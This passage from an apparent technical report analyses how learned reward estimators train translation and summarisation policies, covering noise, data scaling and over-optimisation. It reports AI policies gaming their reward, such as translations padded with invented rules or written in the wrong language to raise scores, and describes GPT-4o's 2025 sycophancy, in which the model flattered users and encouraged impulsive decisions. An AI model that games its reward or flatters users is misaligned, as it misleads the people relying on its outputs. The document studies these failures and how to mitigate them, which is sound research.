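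The temperature and the learning rate were the settings that mattered most in the Heidelberg experiments. The researchers used development data to tune both and to stop training before quality fell. The TED development set has 6,969 sentences with reference translations, so they could use references for these choices even though the policy never trained on TED references. A project that has only ratings would have to make the same choices with less information.

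### What the policy gained

The table gives BLEU scores on 6,750 TED test sentences. "Simulated" means the researchers calculated the judgements from reference translations instead of asking people.

| Training signal | Source of judgements | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (general system) | – | 27.0 | – |
| Logged ratings | Human | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| Logged ratings | Simulated | 27.5 | 0.5 |
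| Pairwise estimator | Human | 27.8 | 0.8 |
| Pairwise estimator | Simulated | 27.8 | 0.8 |
| Regression estimator | Human | 28.1 | 1.1 |
| Regression estimator | Human, filtered raters | 28.1 | 1.1 |
| Regression estimator | Simulated | 28.2 | 1.2 |
| Direct reward for every sample | Simulated | 32.5 | 5.5 |

All the gains are statistically significant, and two other automatic measures, METEOR and BEER, show the same pattern. The results with estimators are averages of three runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.20. Regression's lead of 0.3 over pairwise training on human judgements is larger than the spread between runs. But the runs probably shared one estimator of each kind, in which case the spread doesn't include variation from training the estimator.

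Replacing simulated judgements with human ones lowered the regression policy's score by 0.1 points and did not lower the scores of the other two methods. Replacing the direct reward with an estimate reduced the score by 4.3 points, from 32.5 to 28.2. On these figures, rater noise was a minor problem, and the main difficulty was generalising from 800 translations to the rest of the TED data. An estimator trained on perfectly consistent labels would have achieved only about a fifth of the available gain.

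Both differences need some correction. The 0.1 difference probably understates the harm from noise in human ratings, because every estimator also trained on the 90,000 auxiliary translations with exact BLEU scores. Only the 800 in-domain labels changed between the two conditions, and these supplied about a fifth of the training batches. The human labels were also averages over a whole panel, so the result provides little evidence about single ratings. BLEU may understate the quality of an estimator trained on human judgements, because people can reward a good translation that differs from the reference.

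The 4.3 points probably overstate what a better estimator could recover. The direct reward was GLEU, a sentence-level relative of BLEU, while the estimators learned from a smoothed sentence-level BLEU. More importantly, the direct reward compared each sample with its reference translation. The policy could therefore learn the wording of 153,000 TED references, and it was then tested on similarity to other TED references. A perfect human judge who never saw a reference would give less specific guidance, and the resulting policy might score well below 32.5 even if readers liked its translations as much.

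The comparison between logged ratings and estimators is also confounded, because the estimators used the auxiliary data and the log-trained policy did not. The regression estimator's extra 0.6 points may therefore come partly from the additional BLEU scores. Training a policy directly on the 800 ratings and the 90,000 auxiliary translations together would have separated the effect of the extra data from the effect of using an estimator.

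People did not judge the final translations. All three measures compare output with references, so the study shows that human ratings can move a policy towards the TED references, but it provides only indirect evidence that they can improve its translations.

### How input offsets interact with the baseline

Regression may lead for a reason other than ranking translations more accurately. Pairwise training lets the estimator add any constant to all its scores for one source sentence. Whether these constants disturb the policy depends on the baseline.

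Suppose a pairwise estimator has learned the correct gap of 0.2 between two translations of each of two sentences, but adds 3 to its scores for the first sentence and subtracts 3 from its scores for the second. The running average of all the scores is 0.5.

| Translation | Estimated score | Minus the running average | Minus the sentence's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1, better | 3.6 | +3.1 | +0.1 |
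| Sentence 1, worse | 3.4 | +2.9 | −0.1 |
| Sentence 2, better | −2.4 | −2.9 | +0.1 |
| Sentence 2, worse | −2.6 | −3.1 | −0.1 |

With the running average as baseline, any sampled translation of the first sentence becomes more probable, even the worse one, and any sampled translation of the second becomes less probable. Over many samples these changes cancel, but each one adds noise. If the two translations of a sentence are equally likely, a single sample changes the better one's logit, relative to the other's, by +3.1 or −2.9 (times the step size), depending on which translation the policy draws. The average change is +0.1, which is in the right direction, but the standard deviation is 3, thirty times as large. Averaging about 900 samples would reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Subtracting the sentence's own average instead removes the offset.

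Regression doesn't escape this problem, because some sentences really do get better translations than others, and a correct estimator reflects that. Let W, B and V again be the variances of quality within a sentence, of average quality between sentences, and of the offsets. The noise in the gradient is roughly proportional to the average squared difference between score and baseline. Under a running average, that is W + B for a regression estimator with the right levels and W + V for a pairwise estimator with the right gaps. With W and B both equal to 1:

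| Estimator | Running average | Each sentence's own average |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, correct levels | 2 | 1 |
| Pairwise, V = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise, V = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pairwise, V = 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Pairwise, V = 9 | 10 | 1 |

Pairwise training is therefore at a disadvantage only if its arbitrary offsets vary more between sentences than real quality does. With V = 9, pairwise training would need five times as many samples as regression to estimate the gradient equally precisely.

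Current methods mostly avoid the issue by sampling a group of outputs for each input and comparing them. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group, while GRPO subtracts the group's average and usually divides by its standard deviation. An average of four other samples is a little noisy, which raises the 1 in the last column to 1.25. The Heidelberg policy already drew five translations per sentence, so a baseline of this kind would have required almost no extra computation.

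This explanation for regression's lead is possible but untested, and Kreutzer and colleagues don't report how much their estimators' scores varied between sentences. It also depends on how they implemented the update. Their formula multiplies each sampled translation's reward by its probability, and they compare it to minimum-risk training, an earlier method that rescales the samples' probabilities to add up to 1. If their program did the same, the offset would have cancelled within each group of five. If it used the raw probabilities, as the printed formula suggests, a positive offset would not only add noise but also make the policy more certain of its most probable translations, and a negative one would make it less certain. Repeating the experiment with a separate baseline for each sentence would show whether the pairwise policy then performs as well. If it doesn't, the likelier explanation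 is that the regression estimator scored translations more accurately.

### Policies that people or other metrics have judged

Unlike the Heidelberg study, the summarisation study by Böhm and colleagues included a human evaluation. They used their best estimator, the pairwise one based on frozen BERT, to train two summarisers, and people rated the summaries from 1 to 3.

The more informative test used a summariser that selects sentences from an article and then rephrases them. The researchers trained the selection step once with ROUGE, the original reward, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and once with the learned reward. Three people rated both summaries of 20 articles. Average ratings were 1.75 with ROUGE and 2.20 with the learned reward (p = 0.0057), and the learned reward produced the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles, compared with 15% for ROUGE. The summaries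 trained on ROUGE still had the better ROUGE-1 score, 40.9 against 39.2, so an evaluation based on reference overlap alone, as in Heidelberg, would have favoured the system that people rated lower.

Some summaries still had faults. For example, one attributed a promise by the boxer Pacquiao to his opponent, Mayweather. The rephrasing step, which wasn't trained on the learned reward, could introduce such errors no matter how good the selection was.

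The second summariser only extracts sentences. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 on average, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two existing systems. The three systems differ in more than their rewards, and the new one also received a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, so its higher ratings can't be attributed to the learned reward alone.

Input offsets could do little harm in either system. The extractive system trains a separate policy for each article, so the offset is constant throughout a training run. The other system's reward for adding a sentence is the estimated score of the summary with the sentence minus the score without it, so the offset cancels at every step except the last. This reward also identifies which sentence helped, which a single score for a finished translation can't do. Since the researchers didn't train a policy on their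 regression estimator, the experiment doesn't show which loss produces better summaries.

Tan and Monz tested their pairwise metric, ReMedy, as a training signal for ALMA-13B, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. They used ReMedy to score three existing translations of each source sentence: a human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA itself. They then trained ALMA with contrastive preference optimisation, which favours high-scoring translations over low-scoring ones. They compared the result with that of the same procedure using XCOMET, a regression metric.

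| Scorer | BLEU, 2022 test | BLEU, 2023 test | XCOMET, 2022 test | XCOMET, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 28.6 | 28.0 | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| ReMedy | 29.8 | 29.4 | 90.3% | 88.2% |

The policy trained with ReMedy scored higher than the one trained with XCOMET on every measure, including XCOMET itself by a tiny margin. This is some evidence that each metric doesn't just give higher scores to policies trained on it. But the policy never sampled new translations during this training, so ReMedy only had to rank three fixed candidates for each sentence. That is easier than scoring whatever a changing policy produces, and an offset shared by all three scores can't change the ranking. The two scorers also differ in much more than their loss, and this evaluation, too, was entirely automatic.

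### Why an accurate estimator can teach slowly

An estimator can rank every output correctly and still be a poor source of reward. If it scores a good translation 0.501 and a bad one 0.499, both advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make this precise with reward variance, the variance of the estimator's scores over outputs that the policy samples for one input. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

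(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum training time ten times as long. This holds for both the true reward and the estimated one, no matter how accurate the estimator is.

Unlike the gradient noise discussed above, higher reward variance is usually helpful, because the policy learns which translations to prefer from differences between the scores of one sentence's translations. Input offsets make scores vary between sentences but do not increase the variance among translations of the same sentence.

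To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs and used each to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model stood in for human preferences and supplied the true reward. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked answers exactly as the true reward did but gave them scores that were closer together. They normalised all the models' scores to the same overall scale.

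| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked perfectly but compressed the gaps between rewards improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models. During the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. With longer training, the learned models' advantage disappeared because the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

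Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement after one pass. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.94, while accuracy alone correlated negatively. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the artificial one probably accounts for much of the negative correlation. Accuracy still matters. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate, so the resulting policies weren't the best.

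Reward variance was probably low in the Heidelberg set-up because the low temperature made the samples similar, and because a regression estimator that can explain only part of the variation in ratings will predict scores close to the average. If the gaps between scores are uniformly too small, multiplying all the scores by a constant or raising the learning rate can compensate. Neither helps if the estimator gives different scores only to translations that the policy never samples.

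### Does a more accurate estimator give a better policy?

In Heidelberg, the regression estimators correlated better with TER than the pairwise ones and gave better policies. The regression estimator with the strongest correlation, trained on simulated ratings, gave the best policy. But this compares only five policies, and the largest increase in BLEU coincides with the change from pairwise to regression loss.

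Larger studies of chatbots find a weaker connection between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's improvement. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. As in the previous experiment, another reward model supplied the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Part of their explanation is that some errors do no harm. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never produces has little effect, and so does a wrong score below the policy's current average, unless the answer is one of the best. Other errors help. In one simulation, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre but more probable one 0.8, and all others −1. Trained on these correct rewards, the policy settled on the mediocre output for a long time. When the researchers changed the mediocre output's reward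 to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. A translation estimator that scores safe, clumsy translations too low might speed up learning in the same way, provided the policy sometimes samples better ones.

Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore a misranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations were still weak.

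How well accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the test. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which compares policies trained with 17 reward models, accuracy on the multilingual benchmark M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained over 60%. In *R-Align* (2026), which covers reward models that write out their reasoning, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality was only 0.22 to 0.38. A score that also checked the reasoning reached a correlation of 0.95 on one of the benchmarks. However, the accuracies on that benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow to predict much.

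*RewardBench 2* (2025) suggests that a reward model's accuracy matters mainly up to a point. Very poor reward models led to poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similar results. Policies got considerably worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or was trained on different kinds of prompts, and these mismatches did more damage than a low score.

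For a small project, these are good reasons to test the estimator on samples from the policy it will train, to check that its scores differ between translations of the same sentence, and to start from a large pretrained model if one is available. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes and finds that the largest, with 72 billion parameters, produced the best chatbot, although benchmark scores didn't reliably predict which reward model would work best. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers.

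## When an estimator trained on few ratings fails

When an estimator fails, the estimated reward usually keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs stalls or falls. The cause may be unreliable labels, too few labels, a policy whose outputs have moved away from the rated ones, or a bias the raters share. More ratings help with only some of these problems.

### Ratings that don't measure quality

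*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes the e-commerce trial that preceded the Heidelberg study. Visitors to eBay's Spanish site saw product titles machine-translated from English. They could hover over a title to see the original, then rate the translation from one to five stars. Visitors gave about 148,000 ratings to 69,412 titles, nearly 90 times as many translations as the Heidelberg students rated.

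Three bilingual annotators then rated 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings were essentially unrelated to the customers' ratings (correlation −0.05). For example, customers gave the translated title of a packet of bean seeds one star, while the annotators gave it an average of 4.7.

Disagreement among the annotators also can't explain the missing correlation, even though their Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.12. If 0.12 were the reliability of one annotator, the Spearman–Brown formula would give 0.29 for the average of three annotators' ratings, and a perfect measure of quality would still correlate with that average at about 0.54.

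Many customers were probably rating something other than the translation. eBay didn't tell them what the stars meant, and they may have been judging the product, its picture or the whole purchase. When three annotators reviewed 2,000 of the customer ratings, they agreed with only 42%. They tended to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones, which suggests that many low ratings were complaints about something else.

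The researchers trained a reward estimator by regression on 62,470 of the rated titles. Its rank correlation with held-out customer ratings was 0.10. When they trained the same network on 60,000 sentence-level BLEU scores, the correlation was 0.87, so neither the network nor the amount of data was the main problem. A low correlation with noisy ratings doesn't prove that an estimator is useless, because no estimator can predict random errors. The policies provide a better test:

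| Training | Role of the star ratings | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.38 |
| Logged translations, weighted by rating | Reward | 28.19 |
| The same, with random ratings | None | 28.19 |
| Doubly robust objective | Reward and estimator | 28.41 |
| All logged translations as references | None | 34.47 |
| Only five-star translations as references | Filter | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size | None | 34.16 |

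Randomising the ratings made no difference, so the policy had learned nothing from them. Training with the estimator raised the estimated reward from 53.9 to 55.4, but TER worsened from 0.58 to 0.64. The estimator had given high scores to translations with serious faults.

Using the logged translations as references raised BLEU by about 6 points, but a random selection of them worked about as well as the five-star translations. The policy had never trained on product titles, and it benefited from training on the existing eBay system's translations of them.

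Any project can easily test its ratings by randomising them. If a policy or an estimator does just as well with random ratings, the real ones contain no usable information. The remedy is to ask better questions, since more ratings of the same kind would only measure customer satisfaction more precisely. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues cite the trial as a case where noise prevented learning completely.

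The researchers had more success with feedback that customers gave without being asked. When a customer searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, the researchers rewarded the words in it that matched the original query. For example, a customer who searched for *candado bicicleta* (bicycle lock) showed that *candado* was a better translation of "lock" than *cerradura*, the word in the translated title.

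They trained on about 160,000 such clicks. Compared with training on the same translations without this reward, using it raised BLEU from 34.39 to 34.52, improved TER from 0.479 to 0.469, and raised the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles from 63% to 68%. Most of the gain over the original system therefore came from the logged translations, and the reward most clearly improved the quantity it measured.

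The query words work better than star ratings because they are a fragment of a correct translation, written by someone who wants to find the product. But with this reward alone, the policy would have learned to output nothing but query words, so the researchers had to combine it with ordinary training on the logged translations.

### How many comparisons an estimator needs

A reward estimator can fail for lack of labels even when the labels are reliable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons, so the true reward was known. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance.

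Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't, so the models lacked information that more training steps couldn't supply. Larger models needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that the result about model size contradicts some of their other experiments and may be specific to their set-up.

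The Heidelberg pairwise estimator learned from only 400 pairs and raised BLEU by 0.8 points, so 2,000 aren't always necessary. But its task was narrower than answering all kinds of requests, each label combined the votes of fourteen people, and the estimator also trained on auxiliary data. Christiano and colleagues likewise needed only 700 comparisons for their simulated robots.

Stronger pretrained models also seem to need fewer comparisons. Tao and colleagues built reward models from an 8-billion-parameter language model, using between 100 and 50,000 comparisons, and the answers the reward models chose improved throughout that range. Much of the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, where Gao and colleagues would have predicted almost none. A score for randomly chosen answers would help show whether the model learned anything from the first 100 comparisons.

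Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for a formula that describes this growth. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger reward model as the judge. They then used each trained model to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt. The highest true reward that could be reached in this way closely followed

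a + b√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. This is very slow growth. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%.

For the smallest model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training runs, about three of which used 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If those three had shown no improvement and the rest had improved steadily, the formula would have explained about 96%, so a sharp threshold at 2,000 looks unlikely. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, the figure for the same model fell to 95%. They suspect that noisy labels require more data before the pattern appears. A slow start is harder to rule out with these labels.

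The experiment also has a weakness at the small end of the range. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons and each training step used 600, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and allowed one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500. Some of the growth may therefore come from more varied prompts or longer training. A project with 600 comparisons spread over 600 inputs could do better than the formula predicts.

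A developer can check whether there are too few ratings by training the estimator on a quarter, half and all of them. If accuracy on held-out data is still rising steeply, more ratings should help. If it has levelled off, the problem is more likely to be the labels or the network. But with so little data, the test is noisy. Holding out 80 of the 400 Heidelberg pairs would give a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points in accuracy, too large to distinguish 55% from guessing. Repeating the split several times helps, as does starting from a pretrained model or adding synthetic data.

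### How selecting the best output finds the estimator's mistakes

An estimator can be accurate on average and still mislead a policy, because training favours the outputs with the highest scores. Some of those outputs are excellent, but the estimator has overrated others.

Suppose the true quality q of a policy's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator's score is s = q + z, where z is an independent error with the same distribution. A program samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, which usually has both high quality and a lucky error. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of an output with a given score. When both averages are zero, it is

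E[q | s] = s × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(z)).

The fraction here is one half, so an output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Selection raises the score faster than the quality, but quality still improves with every increase in n.

Now suppose one output in 1,000 falls in a blind spot of the estimator. Its quality is −3, but the estimator scores it 8, higher than practically any ordinary output.

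| Outputs sampled | Score of the winner, random errors only | Its true quality | Score of the winner, with the blind spot | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | −1.1 |

With ten samples, one of these bad outputs appears 1% of the time, so the blind spot does little harm. With 1,000 samples, one appears 63% of the time and is selected whenever it appears. The average score of the selected outputs is then higher than with fewer samples, but their average quality is worse than that of an output chosen at random. The ratings may not reveal the problem, since 800 randomly chosen outputs have a 45% chance of containing none of these bad outputs.

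A rise in the estimated reward while true quality stalls or falls is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured it against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far a policy π has moved from its starting point π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the new policy's outputs. Choosing the best of n outputs gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten outputs and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true reward R approximately followed

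R = d(α − βd) for choosing the best of n, and
R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the initial improvement, and β describes the harm that builds up later. In the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. With more comparisons in the training data, the true reward reached a higher peak and over-optimisation was less severe.

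Random errors like those in the formula for E[q | s] alone can't produce this fall, because true quality would then always rise with the score. The reward models must also have had errors more like the blind spot.

### Over-optimisation in translation

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such blind spots in COMET-QE-DA, a model trained on human ratings to score translations without a reference translation. They sampled eight translations of each source sentence from a policy and trained the policy on the highest-scoring one, repeating this for 10 or 20 rounds.

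The estimated reward kept rising, but in three of four settings the translations eventually got worse according to BLEURT, a neural metric that compares them with reference translations. The table shows the worst case, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on language pairs with relatively little data.

| Direction | BLEURT before | After training on the score | After training with a penalty |
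|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

He et al. traced most of the damage to translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language. In one example, a correct translation of a phrase about drinking whisky scored 2.84. Adding five invented rules for responsible drinking raised the score to 5.60, and a partly German version scored 4.58. These errors were rare at first, but each round trained the policy on whatever had scored highest, so the errors could spread quickly in later rounds.

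The remedy was to exclude any translation that was too long or too short for its source, or that a language-identification program identified as the wrong language. This raised the average BLEURT score above its starting point. But someone first had to read the outputs to discover these errors, and the rules miss others, such as fluent text unrelated to the source. Language identification is also unreliable for languages with very little data.

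These results suggest monitoring length, language and repetition during training, as well as the score. They also show that the metric used as an independent check must not be closely related to the estimator. COMET, a reference-based metric from the same family as the estimator, rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while BLEURT collapsed, so training would have looked successful to anyone relying on COMET alone.

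The Heidelberg researchers limited this risk by sampling at a low temperature and stopping early. Their estimator was also too weak for heavy optimisation to achieve much. Its scores had a correlation of 0.22 with TER, in absolute value. If they correlated as strongly with true quality, choosing the best of 100 outputs would raise quality by about 0.55 standard deviations in the normal model, compared with 2.5 for a perfect estimator.

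An estimator can also fail when a request calls for something different from what its raters valued. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with 1,097 sets of four answers. Language models wrote the answers in each set in four different styles, then wrote a separate request to suit each answer. One request asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community workshop. For each request, a reward model had to score the matching answer highest.

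The best of 24 reward models succeeded 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When reward models chose between just two answers, the best accuracy was 69.97%. Accuracy on pairs can therefore overstate how useful an estimator is for choosing among many samples. One language model that rated each answer separately was right only 20% of the time, probably because it often gave several answers the same top score and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure.

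*RMGAP* suggests that an estimator trained on general preferences may miss specific instructions. A translation estimator trained on TED talks could similarly favour a conversational style in a legal contract. However, language models decided which answer suited each request, and people checked only a fifth of the sets, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable judgements. *RMGAP* also uses fixed answers, so it doesn't measure what happens as a policy changes.

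### A bias that the raters share

More ratings don't help if most raters make the same mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

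A small change in the reward weights can make the policy learn to flatter, even if the raters and their scores stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

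OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The tests before release missed the problem partly because they had the same bias. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and the results of its automated tests generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

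The equivalent in a small translation project would be to train on students' ratings and then ask the same students whether the system had improved. A few checks by professional translators would be more useful than hundreds more student ratings.

OpenAI promised to test specifically for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some models before release. The volunteers will help only if OpenAI asks them more than whether they like the answers.

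### Remedies and the ratings they require

Some remedies make better use of the existing ratings, while others require new ones:

| Remedy | Main use | New human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise disagreement between several estimators | Unfamiliar outputs, too few labels | None |
| Limit how far the policy moves | Unfamiliar outputs | None for training, some to choose the limit |
| Exclude known errors by rule | Blind spots that someone has found | None, but people must read outputs |
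| Rate the current policy's outputs | Unfamiliar outputs | Yes, repeatedly |
| Choose what to rate | Too few labels, blind spots | Yes, but fewer than random choice |
| Change the raters or the question | Unreliable labels, shared bias | Yes, of a different kind |

**Ensembles and uncertainty penalties.** Developers can train several estimators from different random starting points or on different subsets of the ratings. If their scores for an output have mean m and standard deviation s, the policy trains on m − λs, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three estimators score one translation 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72, and another 0.42, 0.85 and 0.95. With λ = 1, the first translation's reward is 0.68 and the second's is 0.51, although the second has the higher mean (0.74 compared with 0.70).

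Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles and similar penalties reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Estimators trained on the same ratings can all make the same mistake, and the penalty is then small where it is needed. In work by He and colleagues, over-optimisation occurred with three different translation estimators, so averaging them might not have prevented it. An ensemble can't detect a bias that the raters share.

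**Limits on policy movement.** A common way to keep a policy near its starting point is to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β here sets the price of moving away. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any given divergence, the true reward was no better than without the penalty, though they warn that other training settings might change this result. Both methods also require a decision about where to stop, and the estimated reward can't provide it because it keeps rising.

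Aouad and colleagues derive a rule for how the limit should depend on the amount of data. In their model, the true reward can rise by at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this ceiling. Suppose p is 1%. With 800 comparisons, the logarithm is 2.8, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 45 outputs. With 8,000 comparisons, it is 5.1, or the best of about 440. Ten times the data therefore justifies choosing among roughly ten times as many outputs.

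The rule shows how the limit should grow, but it is less helpful for setting it, since nobody knows p for a real task. The model also treats every answer as a separate item, so a comparison provides no information about similar answers. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues found the best number of outputs by looking at the true reward. A small project would need new ratings or reference translations to do the same. They also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so they haven't tested the rule on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

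Rating the current policy's outputs and retraining the estimator addresses distribution shift most directly. Christiano and colleagues did this by having raters continue to answer queries during training. Even a small sample can reveal a spreading error. If 5% of the policy's outputs have a serious fault, reading 60 random outputs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the fault affects one output in 1,000, the same chance requires reading about 3,000. The errors in He and colleagues' experiments were rare at first and then increased quickly, so several small checks during training are better than one large check at the beginning.

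**Choosing which outputs to rate.** Developers can find rare errors with fewer ratings by rating the highest-scoring outputs. In the blind-spot example, 10,000 samples contain about ten bad outputs, and these have the highest scores. Rating the top ten would find nearly all of them, while rating ten random outputs would have a 1% chance of finding any. Developers can also rate the outputs whose scores vary most across an ensemble.

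Researchers in fields such as essay marking have studied how to choose comparisons for longer. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, keep a probability distribution for the quality of each item and use it to choose the next pair to compare. In simulations with low or moderate noise, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes recovered the ranking best. At the highest noise levels, choosing pairs expected to separate the items' estimated qualities more clearly worked better. This may be because the most uncertain pairs are often near-ties, which very noisy raters judge almost at random.

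At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with random choices had little effect on the ranking. These experiments ranked a fixed set of items and didn't train an estimator to score new ones, so they don't show how many ratings active choice would save in reward modelling.

Actively choosing which outputs to rate also makes the ratings unrepresentative. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning by Bramley that adaptive pairing can make judgements look more reliable than they are. Their method includes some random pairs, and their proof that the estimates converge on the correct values depends on them. A project that chooses what to rate should likewise reserve some ratings for randomly sampled outputs and use those to test the estimator.
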